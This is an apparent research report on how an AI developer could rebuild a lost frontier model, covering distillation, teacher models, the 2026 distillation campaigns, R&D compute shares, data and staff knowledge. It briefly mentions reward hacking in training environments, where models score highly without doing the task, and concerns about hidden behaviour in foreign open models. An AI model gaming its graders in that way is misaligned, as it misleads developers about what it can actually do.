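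A full recipe should spare the project most of these searches if it records every change made during the run. A team repeating Marin's 32-billion-weight run could copy its history exactly, spikes included, or use QK-Norm from the start. The second option would probably be faster, but the recipe would differ slightly from the one that produced the model.

Even small changes to a recipe can cause new problems. Donaghy and colleagues based Open-1B on the Olmo 2 recipe but trained it with less precise numbers. They had to remove an adjustable part of Olmo 2's QK-Norm because it made the model's attention collapse.

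Post-training recipes transfer less well than pre-training recipes. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they have to run several experiments to find the best settings for each base model. A rebuilt base model may need a new search for settings. For Olmo 3, that search was part of the nine days of post-training, and the team lost at least one of those days to unstable reinforcement learning runs.

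Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, started with much less information. DeepSeek published the weights and described the main steps of training. But according to *Open-R1*, by the AI company Hugging Face, DeepSeek did not publish its training code or explain how it had assembled its reasoning data, and outsiders did not know which settings worked best. Within about a week of the release, Hugging Face set out to build the missing pieces, and its *Open R1* code repository is still labeled "work in progress". This is weak evidence of how long the job takes, because volunteers may have moved on. The outsiders also lacked DeepSeek's staff and their unwritten knowledge, but they already had a strong base model, which a project in case B would not.

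Reproducing GPT-2 became much easier as methods and chips improved. OpenAI trained it in 2019 in 168 hours for about $43,000. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its average score on 22 tests in about three hours for $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI never released the training text, but lacking it did not matter much for the scores. Karpathy used a public collection of web text instead when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model in 90 minutes (Willison, 2024). These runs replaced most of the original recipe, so they show that a project can recover a level of capability without recovering the same model. They also came years after the original, when the solution was well known, an advantage that a project rebuilding a frontier model would not have.

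### What the project would have to redo

A project that still has its full recipe is in a better position than any of these outsiders. If frontier models behave like the smaller ones, its retrained model should have average scores within a few points of the original's. The project could reduce the remaining uncertainty in post-training by training several candidates in parallel and keeping the best.

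A rebuilt model would still give some answers that differ from the original's. The experiments above mostly used exam-style tests, so they are poor evidence of how often a rebuilt model would refuse a dangerous request or misbehave in a rare situation. This is another reason to repeat the safety tests.

Some products also depend on the exact weights. Developers often adapt a model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to work with the original ones. An adapter made for the old model would probably work badly with the new one, even if both models had the same average scores. The same is true of monitoring tools that read a model's internal activity. If the training data for these adapters and tools survived, the project could retrain them fairly quickly, but only after the new model was finished. Customers who had tuned their instructions to the old model's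 behavior would need to check them again. A project that could repeat its training exactly would avoid this work because it would get its old weights back.

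## Experiments on training with and without teacher models

A training recipe may depend on other models as well as on data and code, and a project that has lost those models can't follow it as written. How long this delays the project depends on what the older models were used for and whether their outputs are still on disk.

Older models help to make new ones in three main ways:

- As teachers, they produce text or probabilities for the new model to imitate. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, name Google's Gemma and Gemini among the families whose developers used teachers even in pre-training.
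- As writers and filters of data, they invent problems, rewrite text and score web pages. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), rival developers have used its Claude models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.
- As graders, they judge answers that no simple program can check. DeepSeek gave Claude written marking guides and had it grade answers for this purpose, Anthropic says.

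### DeepSeek's chain of models

DeepSeek described one such chain in its 2024 report on V3 and its 2025 report on R1. It had five steps:

1. DeepSeek pre-trained a base model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. It applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, with automatic checks as the reward and no worked answers to imitate. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote messily.
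3. It collected a few thousand readable solutions, some of them R1-Zero's own after people had tidied them up. It fine-tuned V3-Base on these and applied reinforcement learning again.
4. The model from step 3 wrote about 600,000 reasoning answers that passed a check, with V3 judging some of them. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples, went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on all 800,000 and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. This produced R1.
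5. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

The finished V3 had itself learned reasoning from an earlier model of the R1 type, so the influence ran in both directions.

Suppose DeepSeek had lost all these models but kept its files. To get R1 back, it would have had to pre-train the base model again, fine-tune it on the 800,000 saved examples and repeat the last round of reinforcement learning. It could have skipped steps 2 and 3. Without the saved examples (case C), it would have had to repeat every step in order, including the tidying by hand.

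R1-Zero is also evidence that a project with a good base model and automatic checks can start reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming without a teacher model. Subjects without such checks are harder, because the project needs people or another model to judge the answers.

More recent chains have several teachers side by side. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 were each made by combining separate experts for different subjects into one model. A rebuilding project would need all of these experts again, but it could train them at the same time.

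### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, which the Olmo 3 team used, the student imitates the teacher's saved answers. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even when the teacher is a model that another company runs and sells access to.

A teacher can also supply probabilities. At each position in a text, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The largest planet is", it might give "Jupiter" 90%, "Saturn" 8% and everything else 2%. A student that trains on the text alone learns only that "Jupiter" came next, while one that trains on the whole distribution also learns that "Saturn" is a much better guess than a random word. If p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, and q(a) is the student's, the loss at that position is

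loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In ordinary training, p is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the rest, so only one term remains.

Both methods have the student practise on text that it did not write. In use it has to continue its own text, and after its first mistake it is in a situation that it may never have met in training. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student do the writing. The student attempts a problem, the teacher reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities at every position, and the software moves the student's probabilities towards them. The usual loss is

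loss = Σ q(a) × log (q(a) / p(a))

which is large when the student favours tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely. Liu and colleagues calculated it over the student's 16 likeliest tokens at each position.

For a project that has lost its models, the main difference is that a teacher's text and probabilities can be saved to disk in advance, while on-policy distillation needs a working teacher to evaluate the answers the student writes during training.

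### What a teacher is worth in pre-training

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher affects this prediction only through its own loss. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, beyond which the student gets worse because it can no longer imitate the teacher well. Some students outperformed their teachers.

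Distillation beat ordinary pre-training only when two conditions held. First, the student's training had to be short enough, because ordinary training always caught up given enough data or computation. Larger students could train for longer before this happened. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have other uses. A developer that had no teacher and needed only one model got a better result by spending all its computation on that model.

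The paper counts about two operations per weight per token for running a model on text, a third of what training takes. The table uses this count to show how losing a teacher changes the compute needed, in units of the student's weights times its tokens. It assumes that the teacher has twice as many weights as the student and that both train on the same number of tokens.

| Situation | Training the student | Teacher reading the text | Training the teacher | Total |
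|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities saved on disk | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Teacher survives | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Teacher lost and retrained | 6 | 4 | 12 | 22 |

Losing the teacher more than doubles the compute needed for distillation here. But the project could instead train the student without a teacher, which would take 6 rather than 22, or somewhat more than 6 if the student needs extra tokens to become as good.

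This is fairly good news for a project trying to recover its largest model. Usually no larger model existed to teach it, so its pre-training probably depended little on a teacher. The project's smaller, cheaper models are more likely to have been students, and the project can distil them again once the large one is finished. In case A, last year's model could be the teacher, but it is weaker than the lost model, so it may not save much.

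The evidence is limited, though. The experiments used a single English web dataset and measured prediction error, and frontier models have far more weights than the largest model tested, which had 12.6 billion. Busbridge and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which distillation produced worse models than ordinary pre-training.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Post-training can use reinforcement learning instead of a teacher, and experiments have given conflicting results about which works better. DeepSeek tried both on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. After fine-tuning on saved answers from the teacher, R1, it solved 72.6%. But DeepSeek did not give the two methods equal computation, and R1 was about twenty times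 as large as the Qwen model and had been expensive to train.

Liu and colleagues held computation equal and found that reinforcement learning beat training with an outside teacher in nearly every comparison. Their students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, and most of the outside teachers were finished Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns to favour attempts that score above the group's average.

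Part of the explanation is that on-policy distillation takes more computation per token. By their count, GRPO takes ten operations per student weight for each token the student generates, and on-policy distillation takes the same ten plus two per teacher weight. With a student of 4 billion weights and a teacher of 32 billion, that is 40 billion operations per token for GRPO and 104 billion for on-policy distillation.

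But students of outside teachers also learned less than models trained with GRPO. On a programming test, GRPO reached 46.4%, while the student of the 32-billion-weight teacher peaked at 28.7% after more than a hundred times as much computation. Distillation did worse even on the problems that should have suited it best, which the student had failed in all 32 trial attempts and the teacher usually solved. The answers from students of outside teachers also grew longer until they reached the length limit. With one attempt per problem instead of eight, distillation did better than GRPO on mathematics, but not on programming or a mixture of subjects.

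The result was very different when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through GRPO. On mathematics, the student reached the teacher's accuracy with a fiftieth of the computation GRPO had needed when it made one attempt per problem, and a sixth when it made eight. These figures leave out the computation used to train the teacher, and a developer that has such a teacher already has the model it wants.

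The method is more useful for combining several specialists. Training one specialist in mathematics and one in programming, then distilling both into a single model, took 42% less computation than GRPO took to reach the same performance on both subjects together. The distillation step added only 5.2% to the computation used to train the specialists.

A project in case B has also lost its specialist models, so it can't make the fifty-fold saving and will have to repeat the reinforcement learning that produced them. Using a rival's model for on-policy distillation looks like a poor replacement for that reinforcement learning, at least if large models behave like these small ones. DeepSeek's result suggests that a stronger model's checked answers are still a good starting point.

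### Rebuilding a teacher and then its student

To estimate how much a lost teacher could add to recovery time, suppose the lost model took 90 days of pre-training and 30 days of post-training on all the project's chips. An older, smaller model, which had taken 80 days to train on a tenth of the chips, graded its answers throughout post-training. If the older model had survived, the project would recover in 120 days.

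If both are gone, the project can do much of the retraining in parallel, because pre-training the student doesn't require the teacher. It trains the teacher on a tenth of its chips while the student pre-trains on the rest. After 80 days the teacher is finished and the student has had 72 days' worth of computation. The student then gets all the chips, finishes pre-training on day 98 and finishes post-training on day 128. Losing the teacher as well adds 8 days, which is the teacher's 80 days times the tenth of the chips it used. Retraining the teacher before starting on the student would take 80 + 120 = 200 days.

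The two jobs can't overlap like this if the teacher generated much of the pre-training data and the project has lost that data too, as it might in case C. Recovery would then take up to 200 days, plus the time needed to regenerate the data. The project could shorten the first step by training the teacher on more chips, although training speed rises more slowly than the number of chips. An even older model in the chain would add another step only if its outputs were also missing and no other model could replace it.

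### Saved outputs and synthetic data

The best substitute for a lost teacher model is often the output it already produced. Except in case C, the project still has all the synthetic text and worked answers that earlier models wrote. It also has the results of their filtering. If a model has already scored millions of web pages, the project only needs the list of which pages were kept.

The project may also have logs of its users' conversations with the lost model, although privacy promises could stop it from training on some of them. A popular model's logs would contain far more text than most fine-tuning datasets. They might include the model's full reasoning, which developers often hide from customers.

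*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested how much a teacher model's reasoning helps a student model. Students that trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while those that trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The article gives no score for a student that trained on no Claude data, so the total benefit of the teacher's outputs is unclear.

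Full probability distributions take up much more space than text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability, the distributions for a trillion tokens would fill 200,000 terabytes. Keeping only the 16 most likely tokens at each position, at about 6 bytes each, would reduce this to about 100 terabytes. A project that had not planned for losing its teacher would probably have saved only the text.

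If the project kept its records of which answers people or older models preferred, it could use them to train a replacement for a lost grader as soon as it had a base model.

### Borrowing other developers' models

Open models could fill many of the remaining gaps within days, as they did for Olmo 3. Kimi K3, for example, could generate training data, grade answers or serve as a teacher model.

The project could skip pre-training and apply its own post-training to an open model. Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks, so this might produce a usable model within a month or two. That model could well be weaker than the lost one, and a government project might reject an open model from another country for fear of hidden behaviour.

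Rivals' closed models may be better but are harder to use. Anthropic counted large-scale distillation as a violation of its terms of service, and a rival can cut off access at any time. After a disaster, a rival might agree to license its model as a teacher, perhaps at a government's request. Switching teachers seems technically easy. While the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting Claude's outputs, Anthropic released a new model and saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to it within 24 hours.

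### The distillation campaigns of 2026

American developers reported several such campaigns in 2026, including MiniMax's, and these are the best evidence of what outsiders can do with a model's outputs alone. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In a memo to a congressional committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

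In September, Anthropic published much larger figures, for periods that differ by company. The table uses the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) and adds a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
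| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had earlier told US senators that nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June came from Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Either more than 120 million exchanges took place in July alone, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

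These numbers are large for post-training: Alibaba's total is 67 times the number of prompts in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. But even at 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total is only about 0.75 trillion tokens, or 3% of Beam's pre-training text. Claude's outputs could have supplied much of the material for post-training, but the companies would still have needed to pre-train a model or start from an existing one.

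It is much less clear how much better the resulting models were, or how much sooner they arrived. Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but it offers no measurement. It also has a commercial interest and supports limits on chip sales to China.

The NSA, CISA and FBI make a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say it makes development significantly faster, but their summary does not estimate the time saved. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, although GPT-5 came out about seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. EconoTimes reports that China's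 Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless.

Kimi K3 is perhaps the most suggestive case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot says K3 came close to Fable in performance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions a distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos model, though its overview doesn't name the company. But Moonshot also had its own staff, chips and methods. Outsiders would need a version of K3 trained without Claude data to tell how much Fable's outputs contributed.

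Some evidence comes from outside the American companies and agencies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review makes it more likely that the practice is common, but it doesn't measure how much the practice improves a model either.

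A project that hoped to rebuild in this way might also get less data. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

### A surviving copy that only answers questions

A cloud company might still be running the lost model, with the project able to send it questions but unable to get the files. This contradicts the strict premise that every copy is gone, because a running model's weights must be in some machine's memory. Normally the company could send the files back, and the project would be running its model again within hours or days. The case differs from an ordinary backup only if the company refuses or has built the hardware so that the weights can't be copied off it.

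Such a copy would still be more useful than a rival's model. It could grade answers exactly as the lost model did, and the project might be able to see its full reasoning and probabilities. The project could collect these while it pre-trained a new base model. Collecting 100 billion tokens in 90 days would require about 13,000 tokens a second. A site with many users could probably manage that rate, but a single machine probably could not.

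It is unclear whether the fifty-fold saving would apply here, because the efficient teacher in Liu and colleagues' experiments started from exactly the same base weights as its student. Here, the surviving copy would have started from the old base model, while its student would start from a rebuilt one with different weights.

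## What company accounts and expert interviews say about code, data and staff knowledge

A project that still has its recipe can skip most of the research behind the lost model. AI companies rarely disclose what that research costs, but two did when they went public, and Epoch AI has estimated it for a third.

### How spending divides between research and final runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) computation with their spending on final training runs. A final run means all the training, from pre-training to post-training, that went directly into a released model. The companies spent the rest on experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released.

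For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the totals come from documents they filed for their Hong Kong stock market listings in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations that each released model needed:

cost = operations / (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The calculation is based on the assumptions that pre-training ran at roughly 15 to 35% of peak speed, that reinforcement learning ran at a lower percentage, and that an hour on one chip cost $1.50 to $3. Companies pay for computation some months before they release a model, so each year of spending was matched with the models released a quarter later. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

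| Company | Period | R&D computation | Share spent on final runs | The same share in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 35 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 82 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 45 |

OpenAI could have repeated all its final training runs of 2024 in 35 days if it had stopped all other research and spread the work perfectly across its R&D chips. No real run spreads that well. But even a single 90-day run using all of that computation would have needed only about 40% of the R&D chips on average, so a project in an emergency could probably give a rebuild more chips than the original run had.

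These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's total includes payments to outside computing services but not the cost of hardware it owned, so its true share may be lower. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

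The share of computation used for final training runs may also have fallen since. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole.

### Does the project keep the other 90%?

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes to exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. A project that has lost its weights but kept its notes is better placed to do this than any competitor, because it knows exactly what worked and what didn't. On OpenAI's figures, it would have to repeat the final 10% of the spending but could keep the findings from the other 90%.

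That overstates the saving somewhat, because part of each year's exploration is for models that don't exist yet, and the project still has to run those experiments to stay on schedule. If OpenAI repeated a year's final runs and carried out the rest of its plan unchanged on the same chips, its year of work would take 1.096 years, a delay of 35 days. MiniMax's delay would be 82 days. The last column of the table is therefore also a rough estimate of the delay, provided the researchers can work without the lost models.

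The project would also have to rerun some experiments, because in case B it loses the weights of the small models that researchers trained to test ideas. Those models' scores survive in the logs, but a researcher with a new question about one of them would have to train it again. Denain and Wu also exclude unreleased models from their final runs, and the project may need to retrain some of those if they served as teachers or graders.

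However, a project in case B has spare chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for R&D and the other half to serve users, according to Epoch AI. A company with no models can't serve users, so it could roughly double the computing power available for rebuilding. Chips that serve users may lack the fast connections that a large training run needs, but they could still generate answers during reinforcement learning.

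Suppose the findings were lost as well. OpenAI's R&D computation cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for 2026. When spending doubles every year, all the earlier years together cost about as much as the current one (a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on). Repeating every experiment the company had ever run would therefore take about a year at its current rate of spending. A real project would need far less computation, because its staff would remember the main conclusions and skip most dead ends. But the project might not finish much sooner, since researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

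### What else a project has to keep

The recipe is spread over many files, and some of the tools that go with it are models. The table lists the main artifacts and shows which parts of them are weights and so would be lost in case B. The delays are guesses based on the evidence below. Each is the time added to recovery if the project loses its models and that artifact but nothing else.

| Artifact | Parts that are weights | Likely added delay if lost |
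|---|---|---|
| Training code | None | One to three months |
| Cluster settings | None | Days to weeks |
| Cleaned data | Filters that score or sort text | One to three months |
| Data bought from people | Reward models trained on it | Months, partly during pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Graders that are language models | Months, mostly during pre-training |
| Experiment logs | The small models tested | Little for the rebuild, more for the successor |
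| Test suites | Models that judge answers | Weeks, during pre-training |

**Training code.** Arcee, the American start-up behind Trinity Large, had to build most of its training system within a few months. In an interview with the newsletter Interconnects, its staff said they decided to train a very large model in July 2025, when the largest model they had pre-trained had 4.5 billion weights. Thirteen people worked on the new model every day. They spent about two months choosing a design from published research, then had to implement it. They started from TorchTitan, an open-source training program, and changed much of it. They also practised on two smaller models, which took about 30 and 45 days to train on 512 chips each.

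Trinity Large came out in January 2026 with 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active for any one token. According to VentureBeat, the final training run took 33 days, less than a fifth of the six months. The whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data and the smaller models.

A frontier project that lost its code would have far more experience than Arcee had, but it would also need to rewrite much more code. Arcee's Trinity Large took less than 1/250 as many operations to train as Grok 3. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's technology chief, said the company's reinforcement learning software still needed a lot of work.

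Two larger companies have recently rebuilt their training systems on purpose. Tencent (2026) says it began rebuilding its software for pre-training and reinforcement learning in February 2026 and released a new model, Hy3 preview, on 24 April. Longport's *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* reports that training began at the end of January, so the rebuilding and the training must have overlapped. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training system, including the model design, the optimizer and data selection.

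Both companies could copy from their old code, which a project in case C could not do. But they were also trying to improve on it. Meta says its new recipe reaches the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. Rewriting a system that already worked should take less research than making that kind of improvement.

**Cluster settings.** Software that works on one cluster can need a lot of adjustment on the next. Arcee chose NVIDIA's new B300 chips when much of the software did not yet support them, and the data centre had to take the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4 (*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes about the model). A project that rebuilds on its old cluster avoids most of this adjustment,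 and its engineers would know the machines even without the saved settings. Saved settings are least useful in case E, where the cluster may have changed.

A project that lost its data filters but kept its cleaned data could rebuild the model without new filters. It would need new ones when it wanted to add fresh text for the successor model.

Losing the training text as well is much worse. Arcee left most of the data work to a specialist company, Datology, and still needed many rounds of changes, because data that looked good in small tests did not always work at full scale. Arcee's supervised fine-tuning set alone contained 230 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who conducted the interview, said that a team could instead download the best open dataset, though he doubted it would be quite as good and said that open datasets have too few tokens. This seems a reasonable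 fallback for a project in a hurry, which could start pre-training on open text and add its own better data towards the end.

Frontier developers pay experts to write answers, compare outputs and check facts. Surge AI, which does this work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, has reached $1.2 billion in revenue, according to The Neuron's *Inside the Secret Labs Where AI Learns to Work* (2026). Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on medical questions alone.

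Hiring that many people again would take months, but AI could now do part of the work. Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, argues that models can recreate datasets that once took people a lot of work (Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* summarises the interview). But a project in case C has no models of its own, so it would have to use someone else's. Where people had corrected models' mistakes, a model that makes the same mistakes would also be a poor source of replacement answers.

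**Reinforcement learning environments.** An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Each task in it comes with instructions and a grader that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about what these cost:

- a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering;
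- a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack about $300,000;
- a buyer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

At the usual prices of $200 to $2,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis, which at $20,000 each comes to several million dollars. Both sums are small compared with the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D computation. The start-up Mechanize estimates that developers use about $2,400 of computation to train on each task, so a project that lost its weights would usually pay more to retrain on a task than to buy it again. Total spending on environments can still be large. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year, about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that it spent on model training in 2025,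 according to Epoch AI.

Quality control would probably be a bigger obstacle than money, and paying more would not speed it up much. Models often get high scores without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and making a grader that resists this takes many rounds of testing. One start-up founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

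The project could buy many of its old environments again within days, because a start-up that sells the same environment to several developers will still have a copy. Environments that the project built in-house or bought exclusively are harder to replace, and they are more likely to have given it an advantage over its rivals. If an environment's grader is a language model, the project needs to find or train a new one even in case B, and then check that it is as hard to fool as the old one.

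Experiment logs record failures as well as successes. If the code and data survive, the final recipe already reflects most of what the logs contain, so a rebuild could go ahead without them. Losing them would matter more if a run went wrong, or if researchers repeated old mistakes when designing the next model. Some logs are also training data. SemiAnalysis reports that developers keep records of models' past attempts at tasks and train later models on them.

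**Test suites.** Developers test their models on public benchmarks and on private tasks that resemble real use. Private tests probably cost far less to replace than training environments, since one start-up employee put the demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for testing. But if the project also lost the old model's scores, it could not tell whether the rebuilt model was as good, because it could no longer run the old one on new tests. Public benchmark scores would survive elsewhere, but they would measure little of the newest abilities.

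### What the staff know

In 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team estimated that five to ten people could probably retrain GPT-4 with everything the company then knew and had. That is encouraging for a project that has lost staff but kept its code. However, GPT-4 was two years old by then, and the team had just built a better system for a much larger model. Retraining the newest model would presumably take more people.

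Researchers who change employers provide a rough test of what happens when a project keeps its staff but loses its files. They are not allowed to take their old employer's code or data, but they keep what they remember.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with five others, including the former OpenAI researchers John Schulman and Lilian Weng (Contrary Research). The company released its first model, Inkling, 17 months later, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built Inkling from scratch and does not present it as the strongest model available. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that Inkling does well against similar open models. The 17 months are a poor estimate of recovery time because a new company also has to raise money, hire people, find chips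 and develop products. A project in case C would start with its chips and its whole team.

Meta had the chips and the money from the start. It announced a new lab under Alexandr Wang in June 2025 and released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about ten months later (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). Meta called the model competitive in several areas but admitted gaps in coding and long tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was still reorganising its AI teams in March, which may have slowed the work.

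Chow's *Tencent releases Hy3-preview, its first AI model* reports that Hy3 preview was the first model Tencent developed under Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher. It took less than three months, but it has only 295 billion weights, compared with 400 billion in its predecessor, and Tencent already had a large AI team when Yao joined. None of these cases isolates the effect of the newcomers' knowledge, but together they suggest that experienced people with enough chips can produce a good new model in three to ten months, though not necessarily one that matches the best.

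xAI is the nearest thing to a test of losing people while keeping everything else. By March 2026, nine of the 11 people who had founded it with Elon Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026). Musk said the company "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. It was behind its rivals in coding and hoped to catch up by the middle of the year, partly by hiring two executives from the coding start-up Cursor (The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*). It is hard to tell how much of this came from the departures. Some founders may have left because the company was already struggling, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* notes that Musk had announced such a rebuild at least once before.

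### Knowledge that is hard to steal is easier to lose

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined where this knowledge is kept and how developers could protect their methods from theft. The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, collected views from 20 experts, ten of them in writing, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

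Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike weights, which a company can confine to a few servers, insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. One training recipe can exist in several of these forms at once. Some insights are simple enough to explain in a short phone call, while a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

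Insights are hard to lose, and hard to protect from thieves, because they are spread across code, documents and staff. If the code disappeared, documents and staff could supply much of what was in it, and if some staff left, the code would still run. Simple ideas would be the safest because many people know them. The thousands of small settings and fixes in a large codebase would be easier to lose because nobody remembers them all.

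For security, the study recommends dividing knowledge into compartments so that no single insider can reach all of it. At the strictest level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and those compartments share no network. This would leave a project with fewer copies of each insight and fewer people who understood it, so if one group left, the project could lose a technique that nobody else knew how to restore. It could reduce that risk by keeping several sealed copies of its recipe and training a deputy for each key role.

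The study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is good evidence that knowledge is widely scattered, but it can't show how quickly a team could reassemble it. They did not study recovery, and most of their participants were security specialists, with only one listed as an expert in AI research.

### Which loss would matter most in cases B, C and D

In case B, training would take most of the recovery time. The code, cleaned text and environments are ready, and the project can replace most filters and graders while pre-training runs. In the earlier example, with 90 days of pre-training and 30 of post-training, recovery would take about 120 days, plus any time needed for graders that the project could not replace in parallel.

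In case C, rebuilding the code and data could take longer than the training. Suppose the staff need 90 days to rewrite the code and assemble enough text to start pre-training. Pre-training then ends on day 180 and post-training on day 210. The environments and purchased data cause no further delay if they are ready by day 180. If they take 270 days, the project finishes on day 300, unless it begins reinforcement learning with whatever is ready. Seven to ten months is close to what Meta needed, though Meta also had research to do. The first model might be weaker, because the project can match the size of its old datasets much sooner than their quality.

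In case D, the delay depends on who is missing. If a few people with experience of large runs remain, they can restart training from the saved recipe and finish not much later than in case B. The risk is a fault that the recipe does not cover. Trinity Large's first ten days were unstable even though its designers were there to fix it, and a team that did not understand the design could lose weeks to such a problem. The project would also have lost many of the people who would have developed the next model's methods, so that model could be delayed by far more than the rebuild.

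## Statistics on how fast a repeated run becomes cheaper

The original training time overestimates how long it would take to retrain a model that has been around for a while. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, and the leading developers keep adding chips, so a project repeating a year-old run should finish much sooner than it did the first time. The time saved depends on how fast computation requirements fall and how fast developers add chips, and researchers know one of these rates much better than the other.

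### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If developers can match a model's test scores a year later with a third of the computation, algorithmic progress over that year was a factor of 3. The term is slightly misleading because it also includes gains from better training data.

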